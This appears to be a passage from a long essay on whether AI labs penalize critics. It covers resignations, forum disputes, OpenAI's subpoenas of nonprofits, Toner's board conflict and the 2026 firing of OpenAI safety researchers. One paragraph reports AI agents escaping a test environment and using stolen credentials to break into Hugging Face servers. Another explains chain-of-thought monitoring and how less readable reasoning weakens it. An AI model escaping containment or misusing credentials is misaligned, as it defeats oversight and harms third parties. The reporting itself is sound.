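Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He may have meant pressure to keep quiet or to work on something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast and called for regulation to force the industry to slow down.

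Jacob Coxon was more direct when he resigned in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, responded to him publicly. It also counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at frontier labs since 2023.

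One of the five was *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff statement of July 2026, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing it probably took less courage than readers might infer from the number of names. Fortune reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and employees take little risk by agreeing with their bosses. The statement also directed its request to the government and didn't single out any lab's conduct.

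These cases are good evidence that some insiders will speak publicly, at least when they are leaving or their leaders agree with them, but we can't infer much from them about outside researchers who still hope to be hired.

### Conjecture

The May 2024 commenter's most serious charge was that people had "amplified/weaponized" doubts about groups that openly criticized labs. One of those groups is Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company founded in late 2021. It has accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of building superintelligence because they want to, not because investors demand it.

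In June 2023 two anonymous authors published a critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. They judged most of its research to be low quality, questioned its chief executive's trustworthiness, relying partly on confidential sources, and recommended working at most other AI safety organizations instead. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece that used outdated and private information selectively. Conjecture had criticized effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it suspected that this disagreement about strategy was "bleeding into reputational accusations".

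The authors replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions, and that Conjecture's opinion of the labs had played no part. Their reply is believable because in the post they call OpenAI extremely harmful and say that Anthropic has undoubtedly contributed to the AI race, which they would hardly have written if they wanted to protect the labs. They had also published a critical review of Redwood Research, so Conjecture wasn't their only target.

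But even a sincere and correct complaint can spread further because its target is unpopular, so the authors' motives can't settle whether others amplified the doubts. To find out, one would need to compare how often people warned newcomers about Conjecture and about a similar company with equally weak research that had never attacked the labs. Nobody seems to have done this. Stein-Perlman said that some of Conjecture's conduct had frustrated him, including in ways that fit the labels. The commenter had heard nothing particularly concerning about the company and expected it to face extra scrutiny because it threatened the labs' interests.

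Writing the critique was unpleasant too, although its target was a small company. Its two authors posted as Omega, and the non-technical one wrote on the account's page that the days after publication had been "pretty tough". The post had taken many weekends, and answering comments had taken several more hours that week. The author felt that some commenters suspected them of deliberately misleading readers, and thought people might have phrased things differently to someone who wasn't anonymous. If so, the anonymity that protected the pair's careers also made the reception harsher.

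Other readers encouraged them. One disagreed strongly with both critiques but wanted more people to examine the field's organizations. Someone from Manifund, which was considering a funding request from Apollo Research, asked on Omega's page what the authors thought of Apollo. They had evidently gained some standing as critics, but under a pseudonym they couldn't use when applying for jobs.

The authors had planned to review Anthropic next. A reader later wrote on Omega's page that they were sorry the series hadn't continued. The authors might have stopped because they had become afraid of criticizing a lab, or because they wanted more free time.

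Some people who disliked the critique also seem to have been cautious. An essay against "anonymous hit pieces" accused the pair of mixing facts with gossip and slander, and its writer apparently posted it from a throwaway account.

### Mikhail Samin's post on Anthropic

In late November 2025, Mikhail Samin published a post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy and that people should not take their statements at face value. A member of the company's alignment team responded that he had non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions, and that several of the citations came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic. He agreed with some of the underlying facts but strongly disagreed with the framing. For example, he denied that Anthropic had tried to kill a California AI safety bill. He said the company had wanted to replace a strong but unviable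 bill with a weaker, viable one.

Samin asked for specific corrections and offered to keep any private information confidential. Another commenter complained that without more detail, the employee was mostly asking readers to defer to his judgment.

Richard Ngo, whose conflict of interest a forum reader had once pointed out, objected to the quality of the post. He disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticized in two earlier posts. His main complaint was that readers couldn't tell what Samin knew from what he was inferring. For instance, Samin had written that Anthropic was now basically just as focused on commercializing its products. Ngo asked whether Samin knew how the companies divided their staff, computing power and executives' time, or was relying on the fact that both sell products.

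Ngo also acknowledged that "by holding this standard I'm making criticism more costly", because Samin now had the stress of justifying himself. He would have tried harder to reduce that stress if he hadn't noticed a pattern of careless criticism. He thought that people outside the labs underestimate how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can slip up, but also that the community had historically been too trusting. He didn't know how to balance these considerations.

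Samin answered that a blunt conclusion can also be true. He admitted that one of his earlier posts had been deliberately low-effort but said he had held this one to journalistic standards, and he argued that Ngo's comment didn't meet the standard it set. Ngo had also wondered whether a Russian background explained Samin's readiness to assume bad faith, and Samin called this an attack on his ethnic origin. Ngo said he considered this part of his comment less relevant than the rest, but he defended speculating about a critic's motives as long as one explains the disagreement first.

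A critic who reads this exchange could reasonably conclude that attacking a lab leads to an argument about her own character. Several people did congratulate Samin on the post. He wrote that their congratulations made him sad, because he disliked having to write such things and wished someone else had done it.

### Penalties for bad criticism

Ngo may have been reacting to an attack on a lab, to careless writing, or to both. He had also criticized a well-known essay with the opposite slant, which he thought sacrificed accuracy to promote an AI race. This suggests that carelessness did bother him. His objections to Samin's two earlier posts are weaker evidence, because they concerned his friends.

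A community can demand more evidence for criticism than for praise, even if some of its members don't. During the argument about Conjecture, one safety researcher wrote that a recommendation not to work there needed extremely strong evidence. Another commenter argued that nobody would call someone irresponsible for recommending Conjecture as a great place doing great work, without any details, so a warning shouldn't need so much more proof. The researcher changed his mind and agreed that both kinds of recommendation should meet the same standard.

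Such a double standard would penalize critics even if everyone who applied it cared only about accuracy. Suppose one post attacks a lab and another praises it, and each makes 30 factual claims, three of which are wrong. If readers check every claim in the attack but none in the praise, the critic will face three corrections and the admirer none, so the critic will look more careless even though both made the same number of errors.

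Accusations arguably need closer checking than praise, because a false accusation can make someone lose a job or damage their reputation, while false praise usually does less harm to any one person. But false praise of a lab can still do harm, for example by persuading a young researcher to join a company she would otherwise have avoided.

If readers object only to a critique's errors, they should view it more favorably once those errors are corrected. The revised Conjecture critique had a more neutral tone, left out a reference to a private conversation and gave more specific advice about jobs. The researcher who had demanded strong evidence eventually accepted that its recommendation was appropriate, although he would have worded it differently. At least in his case, the dispute seems to have been about the critique's quality.

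Even a fair standard discourages some criticism, because a doctoral student who knows that readers will examine every sentence may decide she doesn't have time to write it.

### Pressure on people who join labs

Some people in the field also look down on those who work for the labs. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) describes a Bay Area party where someone jokingly criticized a friend for "selling out" by working at a large AI safety organization. At another party, people berated Eevee for saying "I work on AI", until Eevee explained that the work did not involve cutting-edge systems. The post asks readers not to judge or ostracize people who do safety work at large labs.

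Many readers initially took the post as a defense of everyone who builds advanced AI, and it ended up with a score of −4. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a reply that scored +60 that he would respect people less for working directly on the most advanced AI. He didn't want them to be members in good standing of the effective altruism community unless they had a very good reason or made some other major contribution. He reacted differently to safety staff, but warned that a company can easily label commercial work as safety work.

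Habryka announced under his own name that he would lower people's standing because of where they worked and what they did there. The commenters who fear a penalty for criticizing labs don't quote any threat that explicit.

Neither story in Eevee's post comes from a lab employee, so the post is indirect evidence of how lab employees feel. The Anthropic employee who answered Samin hinted at his own feelings when he began by saying that he was "so very tired of these threads".

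In 2025 a student asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people weren't "publicly shaming AI researchers every day". The student suspected that many safety advocates privately hoped to work at Anthropic or another lab and wouldn't denounce a future employer. Someone replied that people who are friendly to Anthropic may just be more optimistic about making AI safe.

These opposing pressures don't necessarily cancel out. A researcher who lives with lab employees may hesitate to criticize their company, while one whose friends want to halt AI development may hesitate to admit applying for a job there. An observer who heard from only one of them would get a misleading idea of what the field thinks.

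### Surveys

No published survey appears to have asked outside researchers whether they hold back criticism of AI labs, and anecdotes can't establish how common self-censorship is.

The closest source on what holds researchers back is a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit that works for better protection of employees in AI, runs it with Coventry University. The questions cover concerns staff could raise, barriers to speaking up and the channels available to them. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and had not published its report.

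The survey's results will need careful reading. All questions are optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer. The organizers include questions about details that only an insider would know, to detect impostors. A more basic problem, which they can't prevent, is that people with a bad experience may be keener to take part, while the most frightened may not trust any survey.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger survey, in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented what researchers think. A survey like this can reveal a gap between researchers' private views and the public debate, but fear wouldn't have to be the cause, because journalists may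 just keep quoting the same famous people.

American academics have answered more direct questions about their own freedom, though the questions were about state laws, not AI labs. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* covers states that restrict the teaching of "divisive concepts" or have similar policies. Among respondents who lived or worked in those states, 48% said the laws limited their academic freedom over their research, and 29% said they had personally avoided some research. So many felt restricted without reporting that they had avoided any research. A survey about AI labs would need to ask both questions, because someone can be afraid of a lab and still criticize it.

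Effective altruists have tried at least one informal survey. The writer who was nervous about funders ran a few quick Twitter polls on how comfortable people were with criticizing various groups. He called them incredibly hasty and warned that the results were very biased, since most respondents were his followers.

A good survey would sample outside researchers from a list someone else compiled, instead of relying on volunteers. It could ask whether they withheld a specific criticism of a named lab in the past year, why, and what they expected to happen if they voiced it. It should also ask whether they withheld praise of a lab, in case fear of looking like a sellout is just as common.

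### Fear and experience

One applicant's story comes closer to an actual penalty than the rest of this testimony. In 2022 the applicant, who had written critically about longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority), applied on a whim to an organization that explicitly embraced it. It rejected the application straight away, citing insufficient commitment to longtermism. The applicant didn't object to the decision. But they had previously dismissed other people's fear of losing jobs or grants as social anxiety, and now thought that fear was more justified than they had assumed.

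Even so, the organization may have wanted staff who shared its aims and not cared what applicants had published. It might have rejected someone who had the same doubts but had never written about them. It also wasn't an AI lab.

The other witnesses mostly describe what they expect to happen to themselves or what they think their colleagues expect. Their accounts are good evidence that researchers fear speaking out, but only documented actions against people who did speak would show that critics are penalized.

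## Actions taken against outside critics

The best-documented action by a frontier lab against outside critics is a series of legal demands that OpenAI sent to nonprofits in 2025. These nonprofits had opposed OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which still controlled the business. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, was suing to stop the plan, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was behind the nonprofits.

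### The subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In American federal lawsuits, lawyers for either side can issue one without asking a judge first, even to people outside the case who may have relevant information. Anyone who ignores a subpoena risks punishment for contempt of court. If a recipient objects in writing, the sender must ask a judge to enforce the demand or drop it. People can receive a subpoena without having done anything wrong, but they usually need a lawyer to answer or fight it.

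*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had filed an *amicus* brief (a statement to the court from someone outside the case) in Musk's lawsuit and had supported some of Musk's arguments. It was also working on SB 53, a California bill to make AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

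Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and had organized an open letter about the restructuring that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. Field (2025) reports in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man with legal papers knocked on Johnston's door on the evening of August 19. Johnston was away in California and eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the Midas Project.

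By October, at least seven nonprofits had revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. NBC News gave the same number, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Field names Encode, the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also received a personal subpoena in August.

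### What OpenAI demanded

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests the company had sent Calvin. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post scathing about the company, reproduces them in full. Five concern dealings with Musk, and in some cases also with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerns Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI in February 2025.

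The other three go much further. OpenAI wanted to know who had ever given Encode money, how much and when. It also wanted every document Calvin or Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure, and every document about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, whether or not it involved Musk. California's legislature was still debating the bill when the deputy came to Calvin's house.

Other recipients describe similar demands. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that her organization's subpoena included a few specific questions about Musk and Meta, and a request for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. The foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship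 with Musk.

Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. If he had complied, the company would have learned which former staff had talked to him, and they might have had more to lose than he did.

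### What the court thought

Judges questioned the scope of OpenAI's requests for evidence. One judge had allowed the company to investigate Musk's takeover attempt during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence. In August 2025 the court said it was reconsidering that decision after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On August 29 a federal magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

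The August 29 ruling was about Musk's bid and didn't settle whether any nonprofit's subpoena was improper. Calvin took the court's remarks as a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct in general, and they suggest that the company was overreaching.

Encode objected to its subpoena and handed over nothing. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon, however, wrote that the lawyers on both sides had been civil, and that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. He added that discovery was closed.

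Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. After three weeks, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The statute of limitations had expired on the claims, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI treated the nonprofits fairly, and there seems to have been no separate ruling on their subpoenas.

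### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He found it suspicious that a safety organization would side with Musk, and he said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming it. He similarly said that Musk might be paying for the other groups' campaigns against the restructuring, since Musk had campaigned against it too. He added that lawyers use standard language to request "all" documents and then negotiate what the recipient will actually produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards.

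In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary gives a similar reason, accusing the groups of dodging the question of who funds them. OpenAI had suspected a link to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

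Encode and the Midas Project both deny any connection to Musk. Kwon described the Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had once written that Musk ran his AI company so badly that OpenAI looked saintly by comparison.

The most detailed rebuttal came from Michael Page, a former litigator who used to work at OpenAI and had collaborated with several of the recipients on a letter against the restructuring. He pointed out that Encode wasn't a party to the lawsuit, that nonprofits often file amicus briefs, and that subpoenaing them for it is highly unusual. Encode's brief also included information about its funding. Of the other recipients he knew of, the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology hadn't filed a brief. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring.

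Page conceded that OpenAI was entitled to some information. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it, so it could ask third parties about his role if its requests were narrow and well founded. The suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The theory about Tesla Place was wrong, but it looks more like a suspicious lawyer's belief than a pretext.

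However, suspicion of Musk can't easily explain the three unlimited requests. OpenAI didn't need Calvin's private messages to legislators about a transparency bill in order to find out whether Musk was paying Encode. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, thought Lee was being "extremely hyperbolic" when he described the subpoenas as scorched-earth tactics.

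OpenAI did not pursue Encode after the objection, which fits all of these explanations. A company that mainly wanted to frighten its critics would have little need for the documents, but litigants also routinely drop requests that aren't worth a court fight.

Kwon himself linked the subpoenas to the criticism, saying that OpenAI picked these groups because they opposed its restructuring and might therefore have Musk's backing. The dispute is over whether OpenAI wanted to punish their opposition or only to investigate it. Opposition alone wasn't always enough to draw a subpoena, since the Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving one by October 2025.

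### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 the previous year, so a $20,000 legal bill would have used up more than a quarter of its income. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expected the nonprofits to face high costs whether they complied or fought. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

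Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He didn't tell the full story publicly until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Bell worried that the subpoenas would likewise distract from the restructuring, and called them "a bit of a distraction technique".

After receiving the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was concerned about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston told Field, and he regarded this as another way to constrain speech.

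This is Johnston's own account, and he seems to have first sought insurance after the subpoenas arrived, so nobody knows how insurers would have treated him before. They might have been wary anyway of a one-man watchdog that criticizes rich companies. But the insurer that gave a reason linked its refusal to the lawsuit, and an insurer can see a client in legal trouble as a bad risk even if it doesn't mind criticism of OpenAI. A lab could therefore cause a critic lasting harm without intending to.

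The subpoenas may also have made other organizations more cautious. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists them among several things about the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit side, that have unsettled leaders of other nonprofits, who also worry about the foundation's close ties to the business. Their unease doesn't show that they have held back criticism, though, and several recipients of the subpoenas responded by criticizing OpenAI even more loudly.

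### Joshua Achiam's objection

One of the most prominent objections came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. When Calvin published his account on October 10, 2025, Achiam responded on X in a personal capacity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him using what was already public. He argued that the company could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy", and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

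Achiam knew the company well, and he clearly expressed a fear that criticizing it could harm him. But he wasn't an outside researcher, and the risk he saw may have had little to do with AI, since most employers would dislike a senior employee attacking their legal strategy in public. Kwon said in his reply to Calvin that OpenAI's staff were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company, but such a policy may not cover Achiam's comments, which were about a legal tactic.

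### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's own ruinous lawsuits against nonprofits that criticized his social network, X. The evidence of a motive is stronger in one of those suits, which X filed in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X said the center had violated X's terms of service when gathering data and had driven away advertisers with misleading claims.

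Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. After examining X's stated reasons for suing, he wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The dispute was about social media and began before X merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, so it isn't an example of a frontier lab attacking an AI researcher. No court is known to have examined OpenAI's reasons for its subpoenas and reached a similar conclusion.

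### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, Helen Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board, which oversaw the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. That month she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions credible through "costly signals", meaning statements or actions they can't go back on without some loss.

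One of the paper's examples compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the paper argues that the earlier release of ChatGPT overshadowed this signal. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released something similar, and the paper credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off.

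The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had reprimanded Toner. He told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended her work as an academic paper. According to The New Yorker, Altman then approached other directors individually about replacing her, and some came to believe that he had misrepresented their colleagues as supporting the idea. A person familiar with his thinking told the magazine that Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

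Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, later confirmed part of this in an October 2025 deposition. He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had supported her removal at least at one point. He didn't remember exactly what she had criticized but recalled that the article praised Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board to publish it.

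OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's connections. Toner had once been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever confirmed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. People in this field are so closely connected that a lab's lawyer can find grounds to question almost any critic's motives.

Toner lost her board seat, but probably not because of the paper. On November 17, 2023, she and three other directors, including Sutskever, fired Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board as part of the agreement that brought him back. After stepping down, she wrote that the board had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023).

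Jurors in the Musk trial heard Toner's recorded testimony on May 6, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she described a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight that led to Altman's firing. The Ringer (2026) quotes her saying he had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths". This resembles what directors had told The New Yorker about his attempt to replace her. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the former colleagues who had testified that he misled or deceived them, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree.

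The evidence that Altman wanted Toner off the board because of the paper is fairly strong, since it includes Sutskever's testimony and Altman's own complaints about the paper. The implications for other researchers are less clear, because a chief executive may object to public criticism from a director, who is supposed to act in the organization's interest, but not mind the same words from a professor. Toner's two co-authors had no seat on the board, and nothing suggests that OpenAI took action against them.

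### Midjourney's bans

Companies can also punish critics by cutting off access to their products. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of movie scenes. He posted examples online and began working with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. They published their results in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*.

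Midjourney banned Southen soon after he reported his first results. He opened new accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Around the same time, it changed its terms of service to warn that anyone who used the product to try to violate intellectual property rights could face a permanent ban or legal action. Marcus and Southen objected that such a rule could discourage people from testing what these systems will copy.

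The timing suggests that Midjourney was reacting to Southen's posts. The company doesn't seem to have explained the bans publicly, but it could argue that he was deliberately producing infringing images, which its new terms prohibit. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether it also banned users who made similar images but never complained about them. Southen's financial loss was small, and he and Marcus still published. But a researcher whose project depends on one company's model could lose months of work to a similar ban, which is one reason some researchers want legal protection for outside testers.

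Midjourney is a specialized image company, not a frontier lab in the sense used here. None of the cases in this section involves a frontier lab cutting off an outside researcher's access to its models because of public criticism.

### Amazon and the face-recognition audit

In January 2019, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, a test of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. Amazon's product, Rekognition, made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Amazon was marketing Rekognition to police forces at the time. Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Raji was at the start of her career.

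Matt Wood, a senior manager in Amazon's cloud business, attacked the study in a blog post within days. He wrote that its conclusions were misleading because it had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, whereas police would use facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. He also said the study had used an outdated version of the software, and that Amazon had found no such differences in its own tests of the current version. Another Amazon executive later repeated the criticism.

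In April about two dozen AI researchers published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. They said Wood's distinction was not a reason to dismiss the results. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year.

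A company is entitled to dispute a study it considers wrong, and Amazon answered this one with technical arguments that other scientists could check. A public rebuttal is a penalty only if it harms the critics beyond disputing their work. Amazon's posts took up Raji and Buolamwini's time and may have made some readers doubt their competence, but there is no sign that either lost a job or a grant because of them.

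Other companies responded to similar criticism by improving their products. Buolamwini's earlier audit, published with Timnit Gebru in 2018, had found large errors in products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* retested the products and found that all three made fewer errors. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%. A researcher who considers only Amazon's response would therefore overestimate the risk of publishing.

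### Refusals of jobs

None of these cases shows a lab refusing to hire an outside researcher because of public criticism, the penalty young researchers talk about most, and no such case seems to be on the public record. The people in these cases mostly had other things at stake, such as a nonprofit's budget, a board seat or a software subscription.

Labs may also have rejected critics without leaving a record. Subpoenas, account bans and corporate blog posts are documented, so the known cases probably overrepresent legal and public disputes and underrepresent decisions about hiring, references or invitations. The known cases also include only critics who were willing to talk about what happened to them.

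The grades in the table reflect how clear each loss is, how well the evidence links it to criticism, and whether there is a useful comparison with people who didn't criticize the company or who criticized it in another role.

| Case | Loss | Link to the criticism | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | Clear: legal work, stress and demands for private messages | Strong: Kwon said opposition to the restructuring was part of the reason, but he denied any wish to intimidate | Partial: a co-publisher of *The OpenAI Files* had not reported a subpoena |
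| Johnston's insurance, 2025 | Clear, on his own account | Indirect: at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk | Weak: he seems not to have sought cover earlier |
| X's lawsuit, 2023–24 | Clear: the cost of defending a lawsuit | Strong: a judge found that the purpose was to punish speech | Weak: nobody has compared similar groups that X left alone |
| Toner's board seat, 2023 | Uncertain: Altman's attempt failed, and she left after the board fired him | Strong for the attempt, weak for her departure | Partial: her co-authors, who weren't directors, faced no known action |
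| Midjourney's bans, 2023–24 | Small but clear: accounts and fees | Moderate: the timing fits, but the terms of service offer another explanation | Missing: nobody knows how the company treated similar users who kept quiet |
| Amazon's attack on the audit, 2019 | Unclear: time and perhaps reputation | Strong: the posts were about the study | Partial: other companies improved their products after a similar audit |

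## Dismissals of employees who raised concerns

Labs seldom explain why they reject applicants, so outside researchers who want to know how a lab treats critics mostly look at what happens to its employees. When a lab fires someone who had raised safety concerns, newspapers soon report it. Outside researchers, who may hope to work at the lab, can read the story before deciding whether to publish their own criticism.

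An employee's firing is an imperfect guide to what an outside researcher risks by criticizing a lab. Employees know secrets and have agreed to rules about handling them, so a lab might fire an employee for something it would ignore from a professor. A researcher who wants to work at the lab can still learn a lot from a firing about how freely she could speak there, provided she knows the reason for it. In the known cases, the company and the employee disagree about the reason.

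### The October 2026 firings

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, both of which test the labs' models. Korbak had worked at Anthropic.

Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on *chain-of-thought monitorability*, with co-authors from across the industry. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. A person or another program can check this reasoning for signs that the model is planning something harmful, but not if developers switch to designs that do more of the reasoning in a form people can't read. OpenAI presumably knew the researchers' views on this when it hired them.

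In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

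On September 1, the technology news site The Information published leaked details of OpenAI's new Astra model, which reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI set out to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time.

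Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the security team found the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. This is weak evidence of a leak because some people use the setting for all their chats, though it may look suspicious to someone hunting for a leak. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers.

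OpenAI had reasons unrelated to safety research to worry about leaks. Weeks before the firings, police arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI has described the offense only in general terms. When the news broke, it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 it repeated that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a significant breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

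*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In that statement, the company didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each of the three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their work with the group was at least part of the complaint.

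Employers often have good reasons to say little about why they fired someone, including the person's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. In this case, OpenAI may also have been unable to describe any leaked information without disclosing it again. But because of its silence, almost everything known about the specific accusations comes from the people accused, who deny them.

### What the three researchers say

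Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company. They published it on October 8, along with individual posts on X.

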